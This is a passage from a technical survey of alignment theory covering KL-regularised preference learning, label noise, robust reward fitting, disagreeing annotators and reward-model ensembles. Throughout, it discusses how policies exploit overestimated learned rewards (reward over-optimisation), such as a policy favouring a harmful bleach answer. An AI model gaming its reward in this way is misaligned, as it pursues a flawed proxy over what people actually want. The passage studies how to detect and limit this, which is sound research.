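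The plug-in policy has a guarantee comparable to a pessimistic policy's when β is not much smaller than the range of rewards, the data come from the reference policy, and performance is measured by regularised value. When β is small, the plug-in policy's guarantee can be far worse, and the two-answer example shows that its actual performance can be far worse too.

### Forward KL

The standard penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, goes by the name of reverse KL. Some training methods use forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which mainly penalises a policy for dropping answers that the reference policy gives. With this penalty the best policy is

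$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},$$

where λ exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one.

With forward KL, the cap of $e^{1/\beta}$ no longer applies, since λ can be arbitrarily close to the highest reward. Suppose an answer with a reference probability of one in a million has an estimated reward of 1 and all others have 0. At β = 0.1, the reverse-KL policy gives that answer 2% of the time. The forward-KL policy gives it 90% of the time, however rare it is under the reference policy, so forward KL offers almost no protection if the estimate is wrong.

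Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, prove that a pessimistic method still reaches error ε with on the order of $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ observations. The covariance argument doesn't carry over. The corresponding derivative for forward KL involves a cube of centred errors, whose sign can go either way even when every estimate is too low. They instead bound the shortfall directly by

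$$\frac2\beta\sum_y\frac{\pi^*(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\big(r^*(y)-\hat r(y)\big)^2 .$$

One step of the proof uses $z-\log(1+z)\le z^2/2$, where $z$ is proportional to $r^*-\hat r$. The inequality holds for positive $z$ but fails for negative $z$, so the proof works only if $\hat r$ never exceeds $r^*$.

However, the bound depends more strongly on coverage. With a separate reward for each answer, it contains the square of $C_*$, and it is unknown whether the square is necessary. As with reverse KL, the rate returns to $1/\varepsilon^2$ when β is small.

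### Preferences without a reward

People's preferences can be circular: they may usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function can produce such preferences. A common alternative is to model the win rate of each pair directly and look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat when both are subject to a KL penalty.

The main theorems of Wu and colleagues cover this setting. Solving the estimated game without pessimism again takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons, but the leading factor is $\frac8\beta\big(e^{2/\beta}+\frac{4}{\beta^2}e^{8/\beta}\big)$, which is about 95,000 at β = 1 and $2\times10^{39}$ at β = 0.1.

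Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, get rid of the exponential, also without pessimism. They fit the payoffs by least squares, compute the equilibrium of the fitted game, and prove an error of order

$$\Big(\frac1\beta+\frac1{\beta^3}\Big)\frac{C_{\text{uni}}\log(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

In the proof, let $v$ be the difference between the learned policies and the true equilibrium, and let $M$ be the matrix of payoff errors for the two players together. Because the game is zero-sum, $M$ is skew-symmetric and $v^\top M v=0$. The remaining errors involve at least one player at the true equilibrium, so the data don't have to cover the learned pair of policies.

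The exponential factor is now part of the coverage constant $C_{\text{uni}}$. Keeping this constant small still requires data that cover every possible policy of one player against the equilibrium policy of the other. If each pair of answers has its own payoff, an answer that makes up one in a million of the answers in the data makes $C_{\text{uni}}$ at least a million.

The same trade-off appears in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), which considers $m$ players with separate goals. Chen and Zhang object that nobody can check whether data cover an unknown equilibrium, so they instead require the data to cover one player doing anything while the others follow their known reference policies. The error again falls as $1/n$, but with a factor of $e^{m/\beta}$, which is 485 million for two players at β = 0.1.

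Chen and Zhang's fast rate depends on the players acting independently, because first-order errors then cancel. If the players can coordinate through a shared signal, the practical algorithm has the slower rate $1/\sqrt n$.

### New comparisons on the policy's own answers

Developers who can collect new comparisons can correct overestimated rewards by comparing the policy's own answers and refitting. Suppose the plug-in policy for the rug at β = 0.1, which mostly recommends bleach, writes both answers in 100 new comparisons. About 45 of them will compare A with C, and C should win only about five of those. Refitting on all the data lowers the estimate for C from 1.39 to about −0.65, and the policy almost stops recommending bleach. This works because the policy often gives the overestimated answer, so the new data are mostly about that answer.

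When an answer's reward is underestimated, the error is harder to correct because the policy rarely gives that answer. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the answer's probability can fall to 1/22,000 of its value under the reference policy. The online method of Wu and colleagues avoids this problem by taking one answer in each comparison from the current policy and the other from the reference policy.

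Kim and colleagues analyse how coverage changes over several rounds of DPO when both answers come from the latest policy. They assume policies of the form $\pi_\theta\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\theta^\top\phi}$ with known features φ, and measure error by the distance between θ and the optimal $\theta^*$. For a policy at distance $r$, the constant for covering the optimal policy is at most $e^{2r}$, which is about 22,000 at a distance of 5, 148 at 2.5, and 7 at 1. Each round brings the policy closer to the optimum, so the next batch contains more information about the answers the optimal policy is likely to give.

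The first batch still has to be large, because it comes from the reference policy. If $C$ is the coverage constant at the initial distance $R$, then, up to constants and logarithms and with β of order $1/R$,

$$n_{\text{fixed}}\gtrsim\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\approx\max\Big\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\log\frac R\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

The first expression is a lower bound for any method, pessimistic or not, that uses only comparisons of the reference policy's answers. For $R=5$, $C=22{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two expressions are 2.2 million and about 86,000. With on-policy data, the coverage constant still appears but no longer multiplies $1/\varepsilon^2$.

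Kim and colleagues can avoid the dependence on coverage by drawing half of each batch from a fixed set of prompts and answers, chosen in advance to be informative about every direction of θ. Two rounds are then enough. However, computing this set requires solving a design problem for every prompt, and annotators would have to judge answers that the model might rarely write.

Repeated training can also weaken the KL penalty, a problem that has little to do with statistics. If each round measures the penalty from the latest policy instead of the original reference, the reward adds up, and after $K$ rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Kr/\beta}$. Three rounds at β = 0.1 are then equivalent to one round at β = 0.033. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the original reference policy throughout. In their language-model experiments, on-policy DPO did better than DPO on fixed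 data and improved steadily from round to round. Their theory assumes that the labels follow the true preferences. If an AI annotator supplies the labels, the policy converges to that annotator's preferences, whether or not they match the true ones.

Wu and colleagues prove that with the plug-in policy, the total shortfall in regularised value over $T$ rounds grows only as $\log T$, again with a factor exponential in 1/β. The learner doesn't need to seek out uncertain answers, whereas earlier methods with the same growth rate added an optimistic bonus to them. Without a KL term, the total shortfall for the best methods grows as $\sqrt T$ on the hardest problems.

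In simulations with six possible answers and β = 1, the plug-in policy's total shortfall grew about as fast as that of optimistic methods and ended slightly higher. The plug-in policy also converged at β = 0.5 and 0.33. These β values are well above those in common use, so the simulations provide little evidence about the range where the exponential factor would matter.

Kang proves a stronger result for the answer that the current reward model ranks highest. Under the same margin condition as before, the total loss from choosing that answer stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds follow. The total also levels off in a simulation. The reward model can thus consistently rank the right answer first while the policy's probabilities are still changing, so a developer who uses the model only to pick the best of several answers would benefit sooner than one who samples from the policy.

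## What if the preference data themselves are in doubt?

The methods so far assume that annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, that one reward function determines all the choices, and that the prompts resemble those the model will later face. If these assumptions hold, the only problem is that some answers have too few comparisons, which more data would solve. But more data don't help if labels are wrong, prompts shift or annotators disagree.

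Suppose A beats B in 74% of a million comparisons. Maximum likelihood puts the reward gap at $\log(0.74/0.26)=1.05$, with almost no uncertainty. At least three situations could produce this result:

- All annotators share a reward gap of 1.05.
- The gap is 2.20, so people prefer A 90% of the time, but a random 20% of the labels are the wrong way round. A then wins $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=74\%$ of the recorded comparisons.
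- Four in five annotators prefer A 90% of the time, and the rest prefer B 90% of the time. A wins $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=74\%$.

An uncertainty set around the fitted reward would be tiny in every case, and it would miss the truth in the last two.

### Random label errors

If a share ε of the labels is the wrong way round, a true win rate $p$ appears as $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p$. This rises with $p$ as long as ε is below one half, so the better answer of a pair still wins more often. The gaps shrink, and large gaps shrink most:

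| True win rate | True reward gap | Win rate with 20% flips | Apparent gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

If 20% of preference labels are flipped, the apparent reward gap between two responses can't exceed $\log 4=1.39$. For a single pair, shrinking the gap has the same effect on the plug-in policy as a larger KL coefficient β, and it doesn't change a policy without a KL term. Across many pairs, the amount of shrinkage varies, so no single β can undo it.

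The order can also change when two answers are compared only through other answers. Suppose A beats a stock answer R 99% of the time, D beats B 90% of the time and B beats R 90% of the time, with no other comparisons. D's true advantage over R is 4.39, just below A's 4.60. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the estimates become 2.09 for D and 1.35 for A, so D ranks first.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the loss for a known flip rate. Let $g$ be the estimated reward of the recorded winner minus that of the loser, and $\ell(g)=\log(1+e^{-g})$ the standard loss. The corrected loss is

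$$\hat\ell(g)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(g)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-g)}{1-2\varepsilon}=\ell(g)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,g .$$

When the corrected loss is averaged over the random flips, the $\ell(-g)$ terms cancel and the clean loss remains. At ε = 0, the corrected loss is the standard loss. The second form, which follows from $\ell(-g)=\ell(g)+g$, shows that the correction adds a constant push to widen every recorded gap. For the pair with a 74% win rate and ε = 0.2, the fitted win rate becomes $(0.74-0.2)/0.6=90\%$, and the gap returns to 2.20. Label smoothing, a common heuristic that adds a small share of the opposite label to each comparison, instead lowers the fitted win rate to 64% and the gap to 0.59.

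The correction restores the scale of the rewards, but it makes thin data more dangerous. In the rug dataset, the good answer A won 731 of 1,000 comparisons and the bleach answer C won four of five. Correcting for 20% flips raises the estimate for A from 1.00 to 2.04 and the estimate for C from 1.39 to infinity, because an answer that would win every comparison without flips would win exactly 80% with them.

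Chowdhury and colleagues also prove that when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are flipped, the corrected method needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times as many at 40%. Their guarantee requires the data to cover the features of every candidate policy, so it is a guarantee for a plug-in method.

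In their main experiment, a GPT-2 model continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. They reversed 40% of the training labels. The average score was 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with label smoothing and 0.99 with the corrected loss, which matched the score of DPO trained on clean labels. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.78 for the standard loss, 0.87 for label smoothing and 0.94 for the corrected loss. This test suits the correction, since a review can't lose points for being too positive.

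Nobody knows the flip rate in a real dialogue dataset, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out comparisons. For a 7-billion-parameter model, their method's win rate improved on the reference model's by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO. The method assumes the same flip rate for every pair, but annotators probably make more mistakes on difficult questions.

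Another option is to build the flips into the likelihood and minimise $-\log\big(\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\sigma(g)\big)$. With unlimited data, this loss has its minimum at the same gap of 2.20, but Chowdhury and colleagues reject it because its average differs from the clean loss. It has the drawback of not being convex, but it never exceeds $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, or 1.61 at ε = 0.2, so a single odd comparison can't dominate the fit.

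### When a worst case over datasets is a norm penalty

Developers who don't know what is wrong with the data can fit the reward to the worst dataset near the one they have, which is called distributionally robust optimisation. *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) measures nearness with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement needed to turn one dataset into the other. Moving a share $s$ of the data by a distance $d$ adds $s\times d$ to the total, and reversing a label counts as a move of distance κ.

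In reward fitting with linear rewards, the data points are the feature differences $z_i$ between winner and loser. If κ is infinite, so that labels are certain, the worst case over all datasets within a radius ρ has a simple form:

$$\min_\theta\max_{W(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q\big[\ell(\theta^\top z)\big]=\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_i\ell(\theta^\top z_i)+\rho\,\|\theta\|_* .$$

The slope of the logistic loss is never steeper than one, so moving a comparison by a distance $d$ raises its loss by at most $d\,\|\theta\|_*$, and using the whole budget raises the average loss by at most $\rho\,\|\theta\|_*$. An adversary can get arbitrarily close to this limit by moving a tiny share of the data very far in the wrong direction. The penalty uses the dual of the norm that measures movement. If movement is measured by Euclidean length, the penalty uses the Euclidean length of the weight vector, and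 if it is measured by the largest change in any one feature, the penalty uses the sum of the absolute weights.

*Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016) proves the exact match for logistic regression and support vector machines, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) presents it as a special case of robust classification. For reward learning, the robust method is therefore the standard pipeline with a familiar penalty added to the reward fit. When ρ = 0, the penalty vanishes and the reward fit reduces to maximum likelihood.

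The policy can still change a lot. In the rug example, suppose A and C have one feature each, B is set to zero, and the penalty is the sum of absolute weights. At ρ = 0.001, the estimate for A falls from 1.00 to 0.99 and that for C from 1.39 to 0.40. Even at β = 0.1, the policy then almost always gives A. The penalty works here because the five comparisons of C only weakly constrain C's weight.

Certain labels are an odd assumption for preference data. As Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note, an infinite κ means that the features fully determine the label, while in the Bradley-Terry model the worse answer sometimes wins. With a finite κ, the worst-case loss gains the term

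$$\frac1N\sum_i\max\{0,\;\theta^\top z_i-\lambda\kappa\},$$

where λ is the adversary's price per unit of movement and is at least $\|\theta\|_*$. Reversing a label raises that comparison's loss by exactly its margin $\theta^\top z_i$, so the adversary reverses the comparisons that the model fits most confidently.

The theory also gives the ρ needed for the set to contain the true distribution. With $d$ features and a large enough number of comparisons $N$, the required ρ shrinks only as $N^{-1/d}$. For 4,096 features, a million times as many comparisons would reduce it by 0.3%, so in practice developers have to tune ρ like any other penalty weight.

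### Reweighting the hardest comparisons

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, want a model that still works when prompts change. They keep both stages of the standard pipeline and make each one robust:

$$\hat r=\arg\min_r\max_{D:\,d(D,D_{\text{src}})\le\rho}\mathbb E_D\big[-\log\sigma(r(x,y^w)-r(x,y^l))\big],$$

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\min_{D:\,d(D,D_{\text{src}})\le\rho}\mathbb E_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\hat r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

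Here $D_{\text{src}}$ is the training distribution and $d$ is usually the total variation distance. At each step the algorithm draws a batch of comparisons, finds the weights within distance ρ of equal weights that maximize the batch's weighted loss, and takes a gradient step using those weights. For total variation, this means moving a share ρ of the total weight from the comparisons with the lowest loss to the one with the highest. In a batch of ten with ρ = 0.2, the comparison with the highest loss gets a weight of 30% instead of 10%, and the two with the lowest loss get none.

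The second stage changes nothing if the policy can treat each prompt separately, because the adversary in that stage only reweights prompts and the plug-in policy already has the highest regularised value on every prompt. Reweighting matters in practice because a single network serves all prompts and training stops before it is optimal on each.

The first stage does change the target, because its adversary can reweight results as well as prompts. If the dataset contained only the pair with a 74% win rate, ρ = 0.1 would lower the fitted win rate to 64%, and at ρ = 0.24 or above, the fit would treat the two answers as equal.

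Mandal and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, where a model has to score the better of two answers higher. These are the accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs:

| ρ | Reasoning | Hard chat | Average of four categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (standard) | 66.8 | 45.0 | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 68.9 | 44.3 | 72.7 |
| 0.2 | 71.4 | 42.5 | 72.9 |
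| 0.4 | 52.1 | 33.5 | 61.0 |
| 1.0 | 44.7 | 32.3 | 46.4 |

The gain in the average is about the size of its standard error. At ρ = 0.2, reasoning improves by 4.6 points but hard chat gets worse. At ρ = 0.4 and above, the reward model is much worse than the standard one. Mandal and colleagues say they don't know why reasoning improves.

The policies improved a little. With reinforcement learning and ρ = 0.1, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 68.1% on one dataset outside the training distribution and from 59.9% to 61.6% on another, with no change on held-out data from the training distribution. A robust version of DPO raised accuracy on the second outside dataset from 61.1% to 64.4% at ρ = 0.4. But its accuracy on held-out data also rose, from 60.9% to 64.5% at ρ = 1. A worst-case method should lose some accuracy on data from the training distribution, so part of the gain may come from training harder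 on difficult examples and have little to do with distribution shift.

### Wasserstein and KL versions of DPO

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the same idea to DPO with two other distances. With a KL distance between datasets, each comparison gets a weight

$$w_i\propto e^{\ell_i/\tau},$$

where $\ell_i$ is its DPO loss. A very large τ gives equal weights and standard DPO. With losses of 0.1, 0.7 and 3.0 and τ = 1, the hardest comparison gets 87% of the weight. Their larger experiments use τ = 0.005 and 0.01. By this formula, at τ = 0.005 a loss that is only 0.01 higher means 7.4 times the weight.

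Their Wasserstein version adds a penalty of ρ times the root-mean-square gradient of the loss with respect to the data. For a linear reward this gradient has length $\|\theta\|\,\sigma(-\theta^\top z_i)$, so the penalty is again a norm penalty, but comparisons the model already fits well add little to it. It differs from the plain norm penalty because the distance used here weights long moves of the data points more heavily.

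Reweighting only changes how much existing comparisons count, so it cannot reveal that future users want something no annotator ever chose. The Wasserstein adversary can move comparisons to new points in feature space, but the chosen distance between features constrains those moves.

Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences for text expressing fear and tested it on preferences that shifted towards anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and got worse as the mixture changed, while both robust versions stayed stable. They also trained Llama models on another reward model's preferences and ran standard benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the KL version with τ = 0.01 scored higher than DPO on instruction following (0.75 against 0.62) and mathematics (0.22 against 0.03), but lower on multistep reasoning (0.36 against 0.44). The comparison doesn't include the model before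 preference training, so the robust version may have scored higher because it avoided damage that DPO caused, rather than because it taught the model more.

For log-linear policies, Xu and colleagues prove that both robust estimates converge to their targets at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$, slower than the $n^{-1/2}$ rate for DPO. Each target is the policy that minimizes the corresponding robust loss, which may not be the policy with the highest true reward.

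*DRO-REBEL* (Sahu and Wells, 2025) shows that the slower rate came from the proof technique and that both methods can reach $n^{-1/2}$. It also shows that the worst-case rate is $n^{-1/4}$ if the uncertainty set has to keep containing the true distribution. A radius that shrinks faster restores $n^{-1/2}$, but the set may then exclude the true distribution, and the robust loss approaches the standard loss.

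Their own method replaces the logistic loss with a regression. It starts from a reward function $r$ that assigns numbers to answers, and samples two answers from the current policy. Let $\Delta_r$ be the reward of the first answer minus that of the second, and let $\Delta_\theta$ be the amount by which the new policy raises the log-odds of the first answer against the second. Each update minimises the worst-case average of

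$$\left(\frac{\Delta_\theta}{\eta}-\Delta_r\right)^2,$$

where η is the step size, so the change in log-odds comes to match η times the reward difference. This removes a factor that is exponential in β and the size of the weights from the error bounds. It also makes it easy to see when robustness has no effect. If the policy can match every reward difference exactly, every loss is zero, and no reweighting changes the solution. The standard regression and its KL or chi-squared robust version then agree. With a logistic loss and inconsistent annotators this doesn't happen, because some loss always remains. The regression takes $r$ as given, so it offers no protection if the reward function itself is wrong.

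### A worst case over labels

Some datasets contain a ranking of several answers to each prompt. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, keep the prompts and answers fixed and let an adversary change only the ranking. Their loss is

$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(\text{recorded ranking})+\rho\,\max_{\text{rankings}}\ell .$$

Here $\ell$ comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by choosing the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on. Ten answers have 3.6 million possible rankings, but the worst is always the reverse of the model's current ranking, so a single sort finds it.

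With two answers and an observed win rate $p$ above one half, this loss fits a win rate of $(1-\rho)p$ or one half, whichever is higher. For $p$ = 74% and ρ = 0.2, the fitted win rate is 59%, a gap of 0.37. The noise-corrected loss gave a gap of 2.20 for the same data and the same 20% doubt. The correction widens the gap on the assumption that random flips have shrunk it, whereas the robust loss narrows the gap in case an adversary has inflated it.

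Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on rankings of four answers and measured how well its ranking correlated with clean held-out ones:

| Training labels | DPO | Total variation DPO | KL DPO | Listwise | Robust listwise, ρ = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.338 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Close pair swapped in 40% of rankings | 0.291 | 0.319 | 0.318 | 0.348 | 0.356 |
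| Worse answer put first in 40% | 0.302 | 0.282 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Worse answer put first in all | 0.039 | −0.056 | −0.016 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

The robust listwise loss performs slightly worse than the ordinary listwise loss when the labels are clean and helps most when they are very bad. At ρ = 0.1, it did worse than the ordinary loss in all four rows.

The total variation and KL versions of DPO help when labels are clean or the labels of close pairs are swapped, but they do worse than plain DPO when a worse answer is ranked first. Both methods reweight the data, giving more weight to comparisons with a high loss. A comparison can have a high loss because it represents a neglected kind of prompt or because its label is wrong, so protecting against shifted prompts can increase the harm from wrong labels.

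### Annotators who disagree

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) considers groups of annotators with different reward functions $r_u$. A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons matches the average win rate, weighted by each group's share of the data. In the opening example, it learns a reward gap of 1.05 in favour of A, although the gap is 2.20 in favour of A for the majority and 2.20 in favour of B for the minority.

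With β = 0.5 and a reference policy that gives each answer half the time, the plug-in policy gives A 89% of the time. Compared with the best policy for each group, it loses 0.07 in regularised value for the majority and 1.79 for the minority. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on a group's loss when one reward model is used for everyone, which they call an impossibility result. The bound grows with how much the group's preferences differ from the others' and with the others' share of the data.

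Their alternative maximises the value of the worst-off group:

$$\max_\pi\min_u\;\mathbb E_\pi[r_u]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

If each group's preferred answer has a reward of 2.20 and the other has zero, the solution gives A and B equally often, regardless of the groups' sizes. Each group now loses 0.76. The minority gains a lot, but the average loss over all annotators rises from 0.42 to 0.76. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much weight the worst-off group should have.

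A single reward can produce this policy without contradicting the theorem. The minimax argument behind RPO also applies to weighted averages of the group rewards, so ordinary KL-regularised training on one such average, here with weights of one half each, gives the worst-group policy. The problem with pooling is that it weights groups by their share of the data and averages win rates instead of rewards.

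The objective also depends on the level of each group's reward, which is arbitrary because comparisons reveal only reward differences. The theorem doesn't address this problem. Subtracting 2.20 from both of the minority's rewards would leave its preferences unchanged but make it the worst-off group under every policy, and the solution would then give A only 1% of the time. Subtracting each group's average reward under the reference policy would avoid this, as would comparing the groups' regret.

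If all groups share the same reward function, their win rates agree, pooling their data loses no information, and the worst-group objective has the same solution as the standard one. The same holds if the groups' rewards differ only by a function of the prompt. Groups that rank answers in the same order but with different strengths of preference still agree on the best answer, but their best KL-regularised policies differ.

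To find the groups, Chakraborty and colleagues start with several reward models, assign each annotator to the model that best explains that person's choices, refit the models and repeat. Then, at each step of policy training, they update the policy to increase the reward of the group currently worst off. In a test where GPT-4 simulated 60 annotators of two kinds, the method had sorted them all correctly by the fourth round.

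They also trained single reward models on unequal groups. With equal numbers, accuracy was 67% for one group and 70% for the other. At ten to one, it was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. Policies trained on another pair of groups had these win rates against the starting model:

| Training | Group A (majority) | Group B (minority) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-group objective | 57.8% | 55.6% |
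| Single reward, 1 to 1 | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 56.0% | 45.0% |

The clustering started from groups of equal size, so the fairest comparison is with the 1 to 1 row, where the gains are two to three points on 50 prompts. Much of the minority's loss in the last row comes from the unequal data. A developer who knows the groups could also correct that imbalance by reweighting.

Sorting people this way requires several judgements from each annotator. Those judgements also let a developer distinguish disagreement from random errors in the opening example. If 20% of the labels are randomly wrong, each annotator picks A about 74% of the time. If a minority has opposite preferences, most annotators pick A about 90% of the time and the rest about 10%. These rates can't be recovered from a dataset that doesn't record who made each choice.

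## Do ensembles and uncertainty penalties help when the reward model is a neural network?

A standard reward model gives each answer a single score and no estimate of how reliable that score is. The usual way to estimate reliability is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ. The models in such an ensemble normally train on the same comparisons and differ only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the data. Five models of the same size need about five times the computation of one, and all five must score every answer the policy generates during training.

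A Bayesian last layer needs much less computation than an ensemble. Like the linear method of Zhu and colleagues, it treats the features $e(x,y)$ from the last hidden layer as fixed and only their weights $\phi$ as uncertain. Each score then has a roughly normal distribution with mean $\hat\phi^\top e$ and variance $e^\top S e$, where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the weights. With 4,096 features, computing the variance takes about 17 million multiplications per answer, while running a 7-billion-parameter reward model takes about 7 billion per token.

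Uncertainty sets of this kind take less computation because they treat the features as fixed. *Helping or Herding?* points out that they therefore reflect only the uncertainty from having a limited number of comparisons, and not the uncertainty about which features pretraining produces. An ensemble can capture some of the latter if its members start from different pretraining runs.

### Three ways to combine the scores

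Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three rules for turning the scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$ of an answer into one reward:

$$r_{\text{mean}}=\frac1K\sum_i r_i,\qquad r_{\min}=\min_i r_i,\qquad r_{\text{var}}=r_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r_i).$$

Suppose eight of ten models score an answer 2 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the minimum is −1. The variance is 1.6 (dividing by $K-1$), so with λ = 0.5 the variance rule gives 0.6.

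The mean is not pessimistic. If one model in five overestimates an answer by 10, the mean rises by 2, and the policy can exploit that. The minimum overestimates an answer only if every model does, but it ignores the other models' scores.

The level of a learned reward is arbitrary, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores leaves its preferences unchanged. But the constant can change which answer the ensemble's minimum favours. Suppose model 1 gives answers A and B scores of 2 and 0, and model 2 gives them 0 and 1. The minimum across the models is 0 for both answers. If we add 5 to both of model 2's scores, the minimum comes from model 1 and favours A. If we subtract 5, it comes from model 2 and favours B. The variance rule has the same problem, while the mean always puts A ahead by 0.5. *Helping or Herding?* therefore adds a small term to the training loss that pushes the two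 rewards in each comparison to sum to zero.

### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from a single worst-case problem. They treat the reward of an answer as a random quantity with distribution $p$, which for an ensemble gives each model's score a probability of $1/K$. An adversary may replace $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to lower the expected reward, but pays a price for the change:

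$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}=-\beta\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big).$$

The minimising $Q$ weights each model in proportion to $e^{-r_i/\beta}$. In the example with β = 1, the combined weight of the two models that give low rewards rises from 20% to 83%. The expected reward falls to −0.50, and adding the KL penalty of 0.93 gives 0.43.

As β grows, any change to the weights becomes too expensive and $\tilde r$ approaches the mean. As β goes to zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score and $\tilde r$ approaches the minimum. The variance rule comes from expanding the logarithm:

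$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\cdots,$$

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the scores and $\kappa_3$ measures their skew. Stopping after the second term gives the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). This is exact for a normal distribution, so it suits a Bayesian last layer. For the ten models it can be far off:

| β | Formula | Variance rule with λ = 1/(2β) |
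| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.60 |
| 0.05 | −0.92 | −14.60 |

At β = 0.2, the variance rule gives the answer a lower reward than any of the ten models does. It can therefore rank this answer below another that all ten models score lower, such as one they all score at −2. The full formula can't do this, because raising any model's score always raises $\tilde r$.

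The formula is also never more than $\beta\log K$ above the minimum. For five models and β = 0.1, this bound is 0.16. So at the values of β that developers commonly use, between 0.01 and 0.1, the formula gives nearly the same result as the minimum rule.

That follows from using one β both to limit the adversary in the formula and to set the KL penalty in policy training. Hahami and colleagues use the same value for both for simplicity but note that the values can differ. In some of their reinforcement learning runs, Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 with a KL coefficient of 0.01. Using 0.01 for the adversary's β as well would have required λ = 50. A λ of 0.1 corresponds to an adversary with β = 5, which in the example gives a reward close to the mean.

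A large λ is also risky with a small ensemble because the variance estimate is noisy. Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, since a few models are too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. But they calculate that the variance estimated from five models has a typical error of 71%. Suppose the true variance is 0.25 for every answer and β = 0.1. The correct penalty is then 1.25 for every answer, so it cancels when answers are compared. The estimated penalties vary by about 0.9 from answer to answer, which shifts the log-odds between answers by around 9 or more. The policy would move towards answers on which the five models happen to agree.

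### The first tests

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and labelled pairs of answers for 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models and used them to optimise a 1.4-billion-parameter policy.

With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500 and reward models of 44 million parameters, all three rules did better than a single reward model. Their final gold scores were about 30% higher with clean labels and 75% higher with noisy ones. The minimum and variance rules showed no over-optimisation in either case. The mean over-optimised only with noisy labels, probably because the models fitted the wrong labels in different ways and more answers therefore had one or two scores that were far too high.

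In reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced over-optimisation but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 removed it without visibly lowering the final score. With a single reward model, removing it required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably. In the noisy-label runs, disagreement among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean, but only about 20% under the variance rule. Maximising the mean therefore does lead the policy to answers on which the models disagree. Using four models instead of three improved results noticeably, but adding a fifth usually helped little.

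*Helping or Herding?* reached a less favourable conclusion about ensembles, using human preference data. It pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, to compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared one. On summaries of Reddit posts with n = 64, single reward models of the largest size gave a win rate of 85.3% against the starting model. Averaging the scores of five models from one pretraining run gave 87.3%, and averaging the scores of five from different runs gave 90.0%.

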